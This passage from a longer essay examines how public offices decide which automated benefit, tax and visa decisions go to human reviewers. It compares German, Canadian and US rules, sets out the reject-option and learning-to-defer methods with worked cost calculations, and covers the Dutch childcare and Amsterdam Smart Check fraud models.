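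The software can't repair the faults, because repairing them means choosing whom to protect. If the office decides that the mismatch rule takes priority in row 7, reviewers get 1,250 files, which take 625 of their 750 hours. If it also sends row 6 to reviewers, they get 3,500 files and need 1,750 hours. So the office will probably let the awards in row 6 take effect, and no one will notice if a family's award in that row is £40 too low. The woman with the bonus is better protected, because the mismatch rule sends her refusal to a reviewer before the letter goes out, whether or not she has children. Even a table with no gaps can fail people, for instance when both income figures are wrong in the same way.

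### Four ways to an official in German tax law

The German parliament added a routing scheme to the Fiscal Code, the country's tax code, through an act that took effect on 1 January 2017. The parliament's research service explains that tax offices must investigate the facts of each case themselves, including facts in the taxpayer's favour (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026). If software assesses a return and nobody looks at it, the office needs another way to meet this duty. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a chapter on the reform, the office does this with a risk management system, software that looks for risky returns so that officials can check them by hand.

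Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, a tax office may assess a return entirely by software unless there is cause for an official to handle it personally. An official handles the return if the risk filter selects it. Under section 88(5), the system must also select enough returns at random for a comprehensive review, and officials must be able to select returns themselves. Under section 150(7), a return that software could assess must include a field for anything the taxpayer thinks calls for an official, and an entry there counts as cause under section 155(4).

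These routes make up for one another's weaknesses. A risk filter flags only the risks its designers thought of, and an official may notice an odd pattern that the filter misses. The taxpayer knows things about her own year that neither the filter nor the official can see. Random selection catches few errors, but it is the only route that gives an unbiased picture of what the others miss.

For random selection to work that way, the official has to examine the whole return. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by a state audit office, explains that reviewers must not limit themselves to the system's hints. The state's tax administration cut the random share from 3% of cases to 2%, the level in the other states, from the 2018 tax year. At the benefit office, 2% would be 200 files a month, about ten of them wrong, and reviewing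 all 200 would take 100 hours. That is a poor way to correct errors, but after a year the office would have looked closely at 2,400 files and about 120 wrong decisions, enough to notice a type of error that its rules don't cover.

The free-text field would help the woman more than any other part of the scheme, if she used it. Under section 93c of the Fiscal Code, an employer or other body that sends data to the tax office must tell the taxpayer what it sent. Section 150(7) then treats those data as the taxpayer's own statement unless she enters something different. The woman could read her employer's figure, notice the bonus and explain it in the field. If she overlooked it, the wrong figure would count as hers. The field is better than an ordinary right to complain because she can act before the decision, but it still depends on her noticing the problem.

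Germany's general Administrative Procedure Act is stricter. Section 35a allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and officials have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Officials have discretion when the law leaves them a choice of outcomes, such as whether to demand repayment from somebody in hardship. They have a margin of assessment when they have leeway in judging whether a condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. Section 24 requires an authority using automation to consider relevant facts that the person supplies and that the automated process wouldn't have found. *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (Birner, 2023) covers section 35a, the tax rule and a third provision, on social benefits.

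Section 35a in effect routes whole types of decision to people, whatever the facts of a case. The tax code is more flexible and lets software attach conditions to a tax assessment if they rest on general instructions from the federal finance ministry or the highest tax authorities of the states. People still make the choice, but they make it once for all similar cases. Supporters of written rules would probably like more decisions made this way. Someone in an unusual kind of hardship might not, since the officials who wrote the instructions never considered her situation.

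### Canada's levels and an American exemption

Under Canada's main rule, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must assess the impact of a system before using it and place it at one of four levels. Decisions at Level I tend to have brief, reversible effects, while those at Level IV tend to have irreversible, permanent ones. In the directive's 2023 text, software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, a person must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision. The Secretariat proposed changes to the text in November 2024, but its web page on the assessment, dated May 2026, still describes human involvement as increasing with the level.

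The directive covers both solely automated decisions and software that only assists an officer who makes the final decision, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign off on the software's output, as an organisation in the EU may be tempted to do with the EU's rules.

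A department can also lower a project's level by earning safeguard points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The percentage of risk points determines the level, with Level III starting at 51%. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. A project with 88 risk points, or 52%, would be at Level III. If it also had 62 safeguard points, just over 80%, its risk score would fall to 74.8, or 44%. That would put it at Level II, where the software may decide alone.

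This has some merit, since consultation, audit trails and better data can make a system safer. But these safeguards don't change what a wrong decision would do to somebody, which is what makes a Level III decision serious. The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must pick the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes a system look safer.

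In the United States, Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code works almost the other way round. Congress passed it in 1998 to require an immediate supervisor's written approval for most tax penalties, but it exempts penalties that a computer calculates automatically. The exemption makes sense because Congress wanted to stop tax examiners from using the threat of penalties as a bargaining chip, which software doesn't do. But it does nothing for a taxpayer whose penalty comes from a wrong figure.

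### Choosing the criteria

These laws and the benefit office's rules use much the same criteria for sending a case to a person. The table lists the six usual criteria, with a condition the office could write for each and the people that condition would miss.

| Criterion | A condition the office could write | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The claimant could lose her home | Many people with small losses |
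| Adverse outcome | The decision refuses or cuts a benefit | People whose award is too low |
| Amount | More than £1,000 a month is at issue | Poor people for whom £40 matters |
| Missing or conflicting data | A field is empty or two figures differ | People whose wrong figures agree |
| Vulnerability | There is a child or a disabled person in the household | People whose circumstances the office doesn't know |
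| Novelty | The file falls under a benefit rule less than three months old | People affected by a change that nobody noticed |

Adverse outcome is the best single criterion in the office's example, where one refusal in five is wrong but only one award in 80 is. Reviewers don't have time to check all 2,000 refusals, so the child rule combines adverse outcome with vulnerability, which cuts the number of files to 600. The rule leaves out a refused claimant who lives alone, and it is hard to explain to her why.

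Stakes are the most defensible criterion in principle, and they underlie the EDPS's advice to match oversight to risk. But they don't help an office choose cases when almost every decision is about rent or food. The Canadian approach is most useful for comparing very different systems, such as one that renews library cards and one that decides on residence permits.

A rule based on the amount at stake is easy to check but can be misused. A threshold of £1,000 protects the office's budget, because a large wrong payment costs it more than a small one, but the same sum matters more to a claimant with a low income. A rule that compared the amount with the claimant's income would be fairer, though it would rely on an income figure that might be wrong.

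Conflicting data is probably the easiest criterion to apply, because the office already holds both figures and the reviewer can start from the conflict. Vulnerability is harder to apply, because the office has to know about a disability or an illness, which means collecting sensitive data from people who might prefer not to share it.

Novelty is the hardest criterion to put into a written rule. An office can list changes it knows about, such as a new law or a new format for the payroll feed, but it can't easily write a condition for a situation nobody has seen before. A trained model can give a low confidence score to a file unlike its training data, though models are sometimes confident about unfamiliar cases too.

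### Software that may queue a case but never refuse it

Canada's visa triage combines several of these criteria and strictly limits what the software can decide. It began in 2017 with a pilot that sorted online visitor visa applications from China into tiers. According to Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, the system approved the lowest-risk tier automatically and officers reviewed the rest. IRCC extended the triage to India in 2018 and to all other countries in January 2022. The software now approves only the applicant's eligibility, and only in routine cases. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. If the software does not approve eligibility, an officer assesses the full application.

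IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, states that none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal to an officer. MBIE, the New Zealand ministry that handles immigration, similarly planned the ADEPT visa system so that people would still make every decision to decline a work visa. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model for deciding which households get humanitarian aid first. The model builds a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

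A rule against automatic refusals directs reviewers' time to the cases where a mistake would do the claimant the most harm. If software wrongly approves a rent claim, the office loses money it may be able to recover, but if it wrongly refuses one, the claimant loses the money and possibly her home. The rule is also easy to state, and an auditor can check it by looking for refusals without an officer's name.

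This works less well when reviewers can infer something about a case from its queue. An officer who receives an application without an automatic approval can guess that the software didn't find it straightforward. IRCC therefore trains officers that the lack of an automatic approval is not a reason to refuse. It is more careful with its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which looks for patterns in past cases where officers confirmed an attempt to misuse a programme, for example with forged documents. The department uses these patterns to pick applications for further verification, but it doesn't pass the tool's outputs directly to the officers who decide. This is a sensible precaution, though it probably can't remove the effect entirely, since an officer may notice that somebody has asked for extra checks.

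Delay can also harm a person whose claim is never refused. If reviewers take four months to reach the bottom of the queue, a claimant there goes without rent money for four months. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared IRCC's published assessment of the visa triage with applicants' discussions on Reddit. It found that waiting and uncertainty were a large part of applicants' experience, and that the assessment didn't adequately capture this. Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants, but a long wait can do harm however many people complain about it. A rule that forbids automatic refusals therefore also needs a deadline for the queue.

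When a fixed budget covers only some of the people who qualify, ranking someone low is nearly the same as refusing them, because the lowest-ranked get nothing. Nowak cites the Novissi programme in Togo, which used mobile-phone data to rank households for cash aid and missed 53% of the eligible households in its rural evaluation. A reviewer could help some of the lowest-ranked only if she looked below the cut-off, and she would then have to take the aid from someone else. Nowak has so far trained AllotNet only on a synthetic population, though the paper also compares its scores with food-consumption data from four real household surveys. That comparison doesn't show how often reviewers would change AllotNet's ranking.

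The rule also doesn't guarantee that the person who refuses an application considers it carefully. Das and colleagues recount complaints from Canadian immigration lawyers about Chinook, an Excel-based tool that condenses a visa file into a short view. The lawyers objected that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version and refused people with generic reasons. IRCC, the immigration department, replies that Chinook uses no AI and makes no decisions. Both sides may be right, because an officer with a summary and a template can refuse someone quickly without AI.

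### Secret rules and published ones

The case for written rules depends largely on people being able to read them, but Germany keeps the details of its tax filters secret. Section 88(5) forbids publishing them if this could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation. The same applies to instructions about which kinds of return officials should examine closely. The German trade union ver.di pointed out this secrecy to the parliament when the rules were still a draft. Germany's federal commissioner for efficiency in public administration had also recommended spelling out vague terms in the draft, such as "cost-effectiveness", but the drafters didn't do so, and the public rule remains vague.

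The objection is that nobody can challenge a rule without knowing what it is. A taxpayer whose return an official checks every year can't tell whether the filter selects her because of her trade or her address, or whether she has been chosen at random each time. The filter may be treating like cases alike, but she has no way to check.

Tax authorities reply that people would game a published filter. If officials check work expenses above €1,000, many people will claim €990. A provision of the Fiscal Code on what tax offices must tell individuals about their data reflects this argument. LawEuro's *Fifth Chapter. Limited liability of public officials* reproduces the provision in English. Its reasons for withholding information include that disclosure could let people tailor their cooperation to what the office already knows or infer how the risk filters are designed.

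This argument is strong when applied to fraud filters but weak when applied to most other routing rules. It assumes that people want to avoid the reviewer, as someone who has invented expenses does, but the woman whose rent claim failed wants to reach one. If the office publishes the child rule, hardly anyone can abuse it except by inventing a child, a fraud the office has to guard against anyway. Publishing a rule that helps people will, at worst, probably lead more of them to use it. Germany accepted this risk with the free-text field, a public routing rule that lets anyone have an official look at her return by writing something in it.

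An office can also publish some of its rules and keep the rest secret. It can announce the share of cases it picks at random, because knowing that officials will fully check 2% of returns doesn't help anyone avoid being picked. It can publish its criteria but not the exact thresholds. It can also let an outside body inspect the secret part, as the audit office in Rhineland-Palatinate did with the state's risk management system. An auditor can find an unfair filter, but a taxpayer who thinks she was treated unfairly would still not learn which rule picked her out.

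Canada shows that publishing documents isn't enough either. The Open Government Portal, the federal government's public data site, has listed IRCC's assessment of the visa triage since January 2022. Das and colleagues still found applicants on Reddit using one another's experiences to work out how decisions were made. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes applicants who can't tell whether the automated sorting affected their case. The published assessment consists mostly of answers to a standard questionnaire, from which an applicant can learn what kind of system the department has but not what happened to her file.

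An individual needs to know which rule selected her case. The woman's letter could state that a reviewer looked at her claim because the payroll record showed more income than she had declared, and give both figures. This would be of little help to cheats. A claimant hiding cash earnings might learn to declare exactly what the payroll shows, but he would probably have done that already.

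## The case for sending people the decisions most likely to be wrong

A written rule treats every file that meets its conditions the same way. The benefit office's child rule sends 600 refusals a month to a reviewer, whether each one is obviously right or probably a mistake. Researchers who work on deferral think reviewers' time is too scarce for this. They would have the office estimate how likely each decision is to be wrong, and give its five reviewers the files where they have the best chance of correcting a mistake.

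Wasted reviews harm claimants as well as reducing efficiency. While a reviewer confirms correct awards, people whom the office has wrongly refused go without rent money. Suppose she spends half an hour on each file and corrects 80% of the wrong decisions she sees. If she picks files at random and one in 20 is wrong, she needs an average of 25 files, or 12.5 hours, to correct one error. If she is sent files of which one in five is wrong, she needs about six, or about three hours.

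### The reject option

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that sorts things into classes should leave a case to somebody else. Whether to use this "reject option" depends on what each outcome costs. Say a review costs the office £20, a wrong decision costs £100 and a right one costs nothing. If the software has a 30% chance of being wrong about a file, letting it decide costs £30 on average, so a review is cheaper. If the chance is 10%, letting it decide costs £10 on average, so a review isn't worth it. The break-even point is 20%, which is £20 divided by £100. If right decisions also cost something, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) subtracts that cost from both numbers before dividing.

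*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no decision with the same 20%. At the benefit office, the software would award the claim if the chance that the woman qualifies is above 80%, refuse it if the chance is below 20%, and otherwise pass the file to a person. The software would only have to place the chance in the right range. It wouldn't have to distinguish 88% from 96%, because it would award the claim either way.

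Wrong refusals and wrong awards rarely cost the same, and the rule can allow for that. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form, in which a case goes to a person once the expected loss from letting the software decide reaches the cost of a review. If a wrong refusal costs £300 and a wrong award £100, the software may refuse only when the chance that the woman qualifies is below about 7%, but it may make an award when that chance is as low as 80%. This is close to the Canadian practice of letting software approve but not refuse, except that here the thresholds depend on the costs.

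Chow also found that referring more cases brings diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which builds on his result, describes the trade-off as most effective at first and less so as the office tries to reduce errors further.

### Comparing the software with the reviewer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, which works if reviewers are equally accurate on every kind of file. On a claim that turns on ambiguous medical evidence, the software might have a 30% chance of error and a reviewer with no medical training a 35% chance. On another claim, with a missing payslip, the software might have a 15% chance of error, while the same reviewer would have a 3% chance after ringing the employer. Chow's rule would send her the medical claim first, although she would prevent more errors by reviewing only the payslip claim.

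Learning to defer trains software to make this comparison. Madras and colleagues proposed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), and Mozannar and Sontag developed the theory in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their method uses samples of an expert's past decisions to train a classifier, which decides cases, and a "rejector", which chooses whether the classifier or the expert should decide.

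Madras and colleagues tested the idea with three types of decision maker. At every rate of referral, software that had learned to defer was more accurate than software with only a reject option, and the best versions beat both the decision maker alone and a model alone. With the plain reject option, the first 10% of referrals were not much better choices than the last 10%. The result is promising, but the benefit office would find it hard to copy. It has a record of what its reviewers decided on past files, but in most cases no independent record of whether those decisions were right.

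### When a review helps

The detection rate d and the false-overturn rate f are enough for a rough version of the comparison. Let p be the share of wrong decisions in a batch of files. If nobody reviews the batch, the error rate stays at p. If reviewers examine it, they miss some of the wrong decisions, which leaves p × (1 − d), and they spoil some of the right ones, which adds (1 − p) × f. Review reduces errors only if

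p > p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f,

which simplifies to

p > f / (d + f).

Suppose the office's reviewers have a d of 0.8 and an f of 0.05. Then p has to exceed 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%, for review to help. The office's overall error rate is 5%, so reviewing randomly chosen files will on average do slightly more harm than good, even though the reviewers catch four errors in five. The table applies these rates to several ways of choosing files, assuming that the 1,500 decisions with the lowest confidence scores include 300 of the month's 500 errors.

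| Files reviewed | Wrong decisions among them | Corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 1,500 at random | 75 | 60 | 71 | 511 |
| 1,500 least confident | 300 | 240 | 60 | 320 |
| 1,500 refusals at random | 300 | 240 | 60 | 320 |

The confidence score cuts errors by more than a third, which is the main argument for deferral. But the last row shows the office could do exactly as well without a score. One refusal in five is wrong in this example, so 1,500 refusals picked at random also contain 300 errors. A score is worth using only if it beats the best simple rule. The fairest test is probably to rank the 2,000 refusals by confidence and check whether those at the bottom are wrong much more often than one time in five.

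The result also depends heavily on the reviewers. If d were 0.6 and f were 0.1, p would have to exceed 14%. Reviewing the 1,500 least confident decisions would then correct 180 and spoil 120, leaving 440 errors after the same 750 hours of work. Both d and f may well be worse on these files than on others, because the things that confuse the software, such as contradictory documents, can confuse people too.

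### The price of a review

A batch's average error rate can be high enough to justify review even when some of the files in it are not worth reviewing. Suppose the 500 least confident decisions contain 200 errors, the next 500 contain 75 and the 500 after that contain 25. Only 5% of the last group are wrong, which is below the break-even point, so reviewers would correct 20 decisions and spoil about 24. Stopping at 1,000 files would leave slightly fewer errors, about 316, and free 250 hours of reviewers' time.

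Most offices, however, run out of reviewers while more reviews would still help. One solution is to add a fixed cost for each review to the comparison. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as the expert's weighted error plus a fixed amount β for consulting the expert. At the benefit office, adding β raises the cut-off from f / (d + f) to (f + β) / (d + f). If β is 0.05, for example, the cut-off rises from 5.9% to 11.8%. The office can increase β until the number of files above the cut-off matches the number its staff can review.

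Managers can use the charge to judge what another reviewer would be worth. If the office could review only 500 files, the next 500 would have an error rate of 15%, and each review would prevent 0.0775 errors on average. That is one error prevented for every 13 reviews, or six and a half hours of work. Managers can weigh those hours against the harm a wrong refusal does to a family.

Recent work accounts for limits on experts' time. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Alves and colleagues (2024) divided cases among several experts, each with a workload limit, using advance estimates of the experts' errors. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) also limits each person's workload, but its system learns who is good at what as cases come in, without advance estimates. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests that a system can learn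 to defer well with far fewer queries to experts during training, which would matter to an office that can't spare reviewers to label thousands of old files.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a language model either answers a query or sends it to a queue of experts, and the downside of a referral depends on how busy they are. A referral adds little delay when the queue is empty, but when 400 files are waiting it holds up everyone behind it. The sensible response is to raise the cut-off for referral in busy weeks. Claimants are then treated less equally than under written rules, because someone who applied just before Christmas could miss out on a review they would have received in a quieter week.

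### How far to trust a confidence score

All of this assumes that the office knows how likely each decision is to be wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls it impossible in practice to know these probabilities exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

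Many models get their scores from a softmax, a formula that turns raw outputs into positive numbers adding up to one. Although the scores look like probabilities, the formula doesn't guarantee that decisions with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, so the office has to check. Reviewers could examine 400 decisions with scores around 0.95, of which about 20 should be wrong if the scores are accurate. If they find 60 errors, only about 85% of such decisions are right.

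A language model's confidence scores need the same check. The model can state its confidence as a number, but it generates that number in the same way as the rest of its answer. An office can also run a case through the model several times and count how often the answers agree. That may reveal some doubtful cases, but a model that reads the same wrong payroll figure five times will probably reach the same wrong conclusion five times. With either method, the office has no reason to trust the scores until it has compared them with outcomes on its own files.

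A score can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Suppose that 300 of the 400 claimants are employees, with 8 wrong decisions among them, and 100 are self-employed, with 12. The total of 20 matches what the score predicts, but 12% of the decisions about self-employed people are wrong. That is twice the break-even rate, yet the office would let all of those decisions take effect because their scores are high.

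Supporters of deferral can reply that offices should set separate cut-offs for different groups of claimants, much as Fumera and colleagues proposed for different classes of outcome. An office knows who is self-employed but may not know who has a disability or poor English. Learning to defer may also help, because it can account for both the software's and the reviewers' weaknesses with a group. Madras and colleagues found that it gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than a plain reject option.

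### Errors the software makes with confidence

The woman with the bonus shows the most serious weakness of this approach. Her income on file is above the limit, so a model trained on past decisions would probably refuse her with high confidence. Her file would rank near the bottom and no reviewer would open it, although the much cruder mismatch rule flags it.

In the office's example, 200 of the 500 errors lie outside the 1,500 least confident decisions. Reviewers never see them, so the office can't learn from them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* assumes this limit, so its system learns the right answer only for the cases it refers. An office that retrained its model only on referred cases would learn more and more about decisions that were already in doubt and nothing about its confident mistakes. Also reviewing a small random sample of decisions, as German tax offices do, would fill the gap.

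Deferral also gives the refused person no grounds to demand a review. If the software is 98% sure of its decision, she can't argue that her case met a condition for review, as she could with a published rule. So deferral can't replace review on request, and few of its supporters would say it should.

The two are fairly easy to combine. The office gains nothing from reviewing more than the 1,000 lowest-confidence files, which take 500 hours. The 200 requests in the earlier example would take another 100 hours, leaving 150 for the random sample and files that the mismatch rule picks out. The woman could then reach a reviewer in more than one way. Better routes may not make people much happier with the software, though. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions.

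### Routing to protect and routing out of suspicion

The score in the benefit office's example estimates the chance that the software is wrong. Fraud detection systems use nearly the same method to estimate the chance that the applicant is wrong or lying. Both rank the files, send some to people and let the rest through. But a reviewer who gets the woman's file through deferral can turn her refusal into an award, while an investigator who gets it because of a fraud score can stop an award she was about to receive.

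The break-even formula leaves out this difference because it counts only wrong outcomes. Fortune (2024) reported on an Amnesty International study of "Model Abroad", a Danish algorithm that looks for benefit recipients who have moved abroad without reporting it and relies partly on nationality. According to Amnesty, 90% of the cases it opened turned out not to be fraud. If we apply the example office's d and f to 1,000 such cases, investigators would catch 80 of the 100 real ones and wrongly penalise 45 of the 900 innocent people. Since p is 10%, above the 5.9% cut-off, errors would fall by 35.

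But all 900 innocent people have been through an investigation. If each unnecessary investigation does about a twenty-sixth of the harm of a wrong decision, the harm cancels the gain. A low hit rate is tolerable when a reviewer only rereads a refusal, because that does the claimant almost no harm beyond some delay. The hit rate should be much higher if an investigator will ask for bank statements or visit somebody's home. Amnesty International goes further and argues that risk profiling by states breaches human rights, citing Danish and Dutch fraud systems and a French system for residence permits.

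### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Netherlands pays working parents part of the cost of childcare. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a mistake can leave parents in debt. The tax authority used a model to look for such mistakes. The main account of it is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The director of the tax authority's benefits department told the regulator that the model was meant to catch errors before payment and spare parents large repayments.

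The department began using the model in 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, which was higher the more closely the application resembled the incorrect ones. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month the department automatically turned draft awards into formal decisions, except for a small number that it held back for checking, including the 100 applications with the highest scores. The department also said that, in principle, it checked every application scoring above 0.8.

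The officials who checked these applications couldn't see which indicators had produced the model's score. An official might find a missing document, as in many files, but couldn't tell whether it had affected the score. Canada's immigration department tries to avoid bias by keeping the outputs of its fraud tool from the officers who decide. The Dutch department let officials know that the system had rated a file as risky but not why, which is probably the worst combination because it raises suspicion without giving them anything to check.

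One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The regulator could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax authority said it had been used since 2013. The director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high one alone. The regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, partly because the department could have used something less intrusive. Foreign applicants' entitlement to the benefit depended on lawful residence, which the model did not check. The department removed the indicator after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. Computable reported a fine of €2.75 million over the department's handling of nationality data.

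For parents, selection could mean that payments stopped while an official asked for evidence. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents who tried to find out which document was missing often got no answer, and a missing signature or a late contribution was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid, which could be tens of thousands of euros. If parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused them a repayment plan. Some lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned in January 2021. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

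The model can't account for all of this. At 100 files a month it would have picked 8,400 in seven years, though the true number could be higher if the department often checked everything above 0.8. The tax authority said its organised-fraud team used the model only to add information to some cases, not to choose them. People chose many of those cases without much care. Amnesty International recounts that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. The punishments came from the law and from officials' practice, so even an accurate model would have sent families into a system that treated small mistakes as fraud.

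The case also shows how little the legal test for solely automated decisions can achieve. The regulator concluded that the decisions were not solely automated, because officials examined the high-risk applications. Parents therefore could not rely on Article 22, although the officials did not know why they were examining those applications. The hold on a parent's money began before any official had looked at the file, so after the 2023 SCHUFA ruling a parent could at least argue that the hold was itself an automated decision.

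### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it began to design a fraud model for welfare applications in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how caseworkers screened each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped that a model, Smart Check, would select fewer people for investigation and do so more accurately. One internal document projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

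The city took most of the precautions that critics of the childcare model would have wanted. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. People can inspect the workings of this type of model. The city consulted its data protection officer, an outside commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of whom approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients, objected in March 2022, writing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment should stop.

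The people who handled the flagged files knew much more than the Dutch tax officials had. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry in the public Algorithm Register, Smart Check labelled applications "research-worthy" or not and showed which data had led to the label. An enforcement employee first checked whether the application really deserved an investigation. If it did, a colleague investigated and gave advice, and a third employee from another department made the decision. Staff had training and written instructions on not trusting the label too much, and they could also send on an application that the model had not flagged.

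Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model with the city's help. The city had trained the model on past investigations and admitted that the labels in that data were open to subjective interpretation. It tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Although nationality was not among the 15 characteristics the model used, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

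To make the model fair, the city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, a measure it thought reflected the harm of being investigated for no reason. In one set of results, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But the Dutch fared worse on another measure: 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were wrongly flagged, against 33.3% of the non-Dutch. Lighthouse explains that when groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on others. The city then adjusted the weight given to training examples until the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost closed.

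In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better at finding the ones who should be investigated. Lighthouse dates the pilot to June to August and reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. But the city's register dates it to April to July, and according to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model. If Lighthouse is right about the screening, the city had no live comparison with its caseworkers.

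Part of the failure came from a badly placed cut-off. More than half of the training examples deserved investigation, but caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. If 7% was about right and the training examples otherwise resembled real applicants, an application that just reached the city's cut-off score of 0.56 would have had only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse also concludes that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. It found the reversed bias harder to explain. Lighthouse's evidence is limited because the city ran the tests, returned only totals, and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

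The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register entry lists the system as out of use, but a version dated September 2025 still contained the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do.

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that this was also a choice, in favour of a process with its own biases. He has a point, and the city would not have measured those biases without the project. The better objection is to the model's purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people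 who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. People wrongly picked by such a model would get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

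## The case for checking the system rather than the single decision

Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' biases only because the Smart Check project led it to measure their work. Some scholars think public offices should measure all their decisions like this, whether people or software make them. At the benefit office, reviewers would find out how often the office gets claims wrong, and why.

The case of the woman with the bonus illustrates their argument. The payroll feed makes the same mistake for other people, say 60 claimants a month, whose files no reviewer opens unless they complain. If one in ten complains, reviewers will correct six figures and close those files, and the other 54 people will get no correction.

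### Mashaw and the management of quality

The case for checking the system predates most of the software. Soon after the US Supreme Court gave welfare recipients a right to a hearing in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that fair hearings would not be enough to make benefit programmes accurate. According to *System Errors and Due Process* (2025), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he called for attention to the "management side of due process" and wanted agencies to adopt quality assurance.

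The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took the same position in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973). It was concerned that claimants often lack the means to prepare a claim properly or pursue an appeal. It wanted agencies to set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, measure their decisions against them continuously, and use the results to improve. It also wanted them to evaluate the decision and the fact-gathering separately. An agency that checked only the reasoning would have counted the woman's refusal as correct.

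Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, asked how much such checking is worth. The American disability programme was spending less than $500 to decide a claim worth about $30,000 on average. If avoiding an error saves the full $30,000, deciding one more claim in every 100 correctly is worth $300 per claim decided and would justify spending 60% more on administration.

Mashaw then rejected this calculation as too simple. A wrong payment transfers money from one party to another, so its cost to society isn't the amount paid. Refusing somebody who is gravely ill also does much more harm than refusing a claimant whose case could reasonably go either way. He thought this was a good reason for an agency to concentrate on clear errors, which are probably also the more harmful ones. For the benefit office, a bare count of errors is therefore a poor measure, because it gives a £40 shortfall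 the same weight as a refusal that makes somebody lose her home.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision

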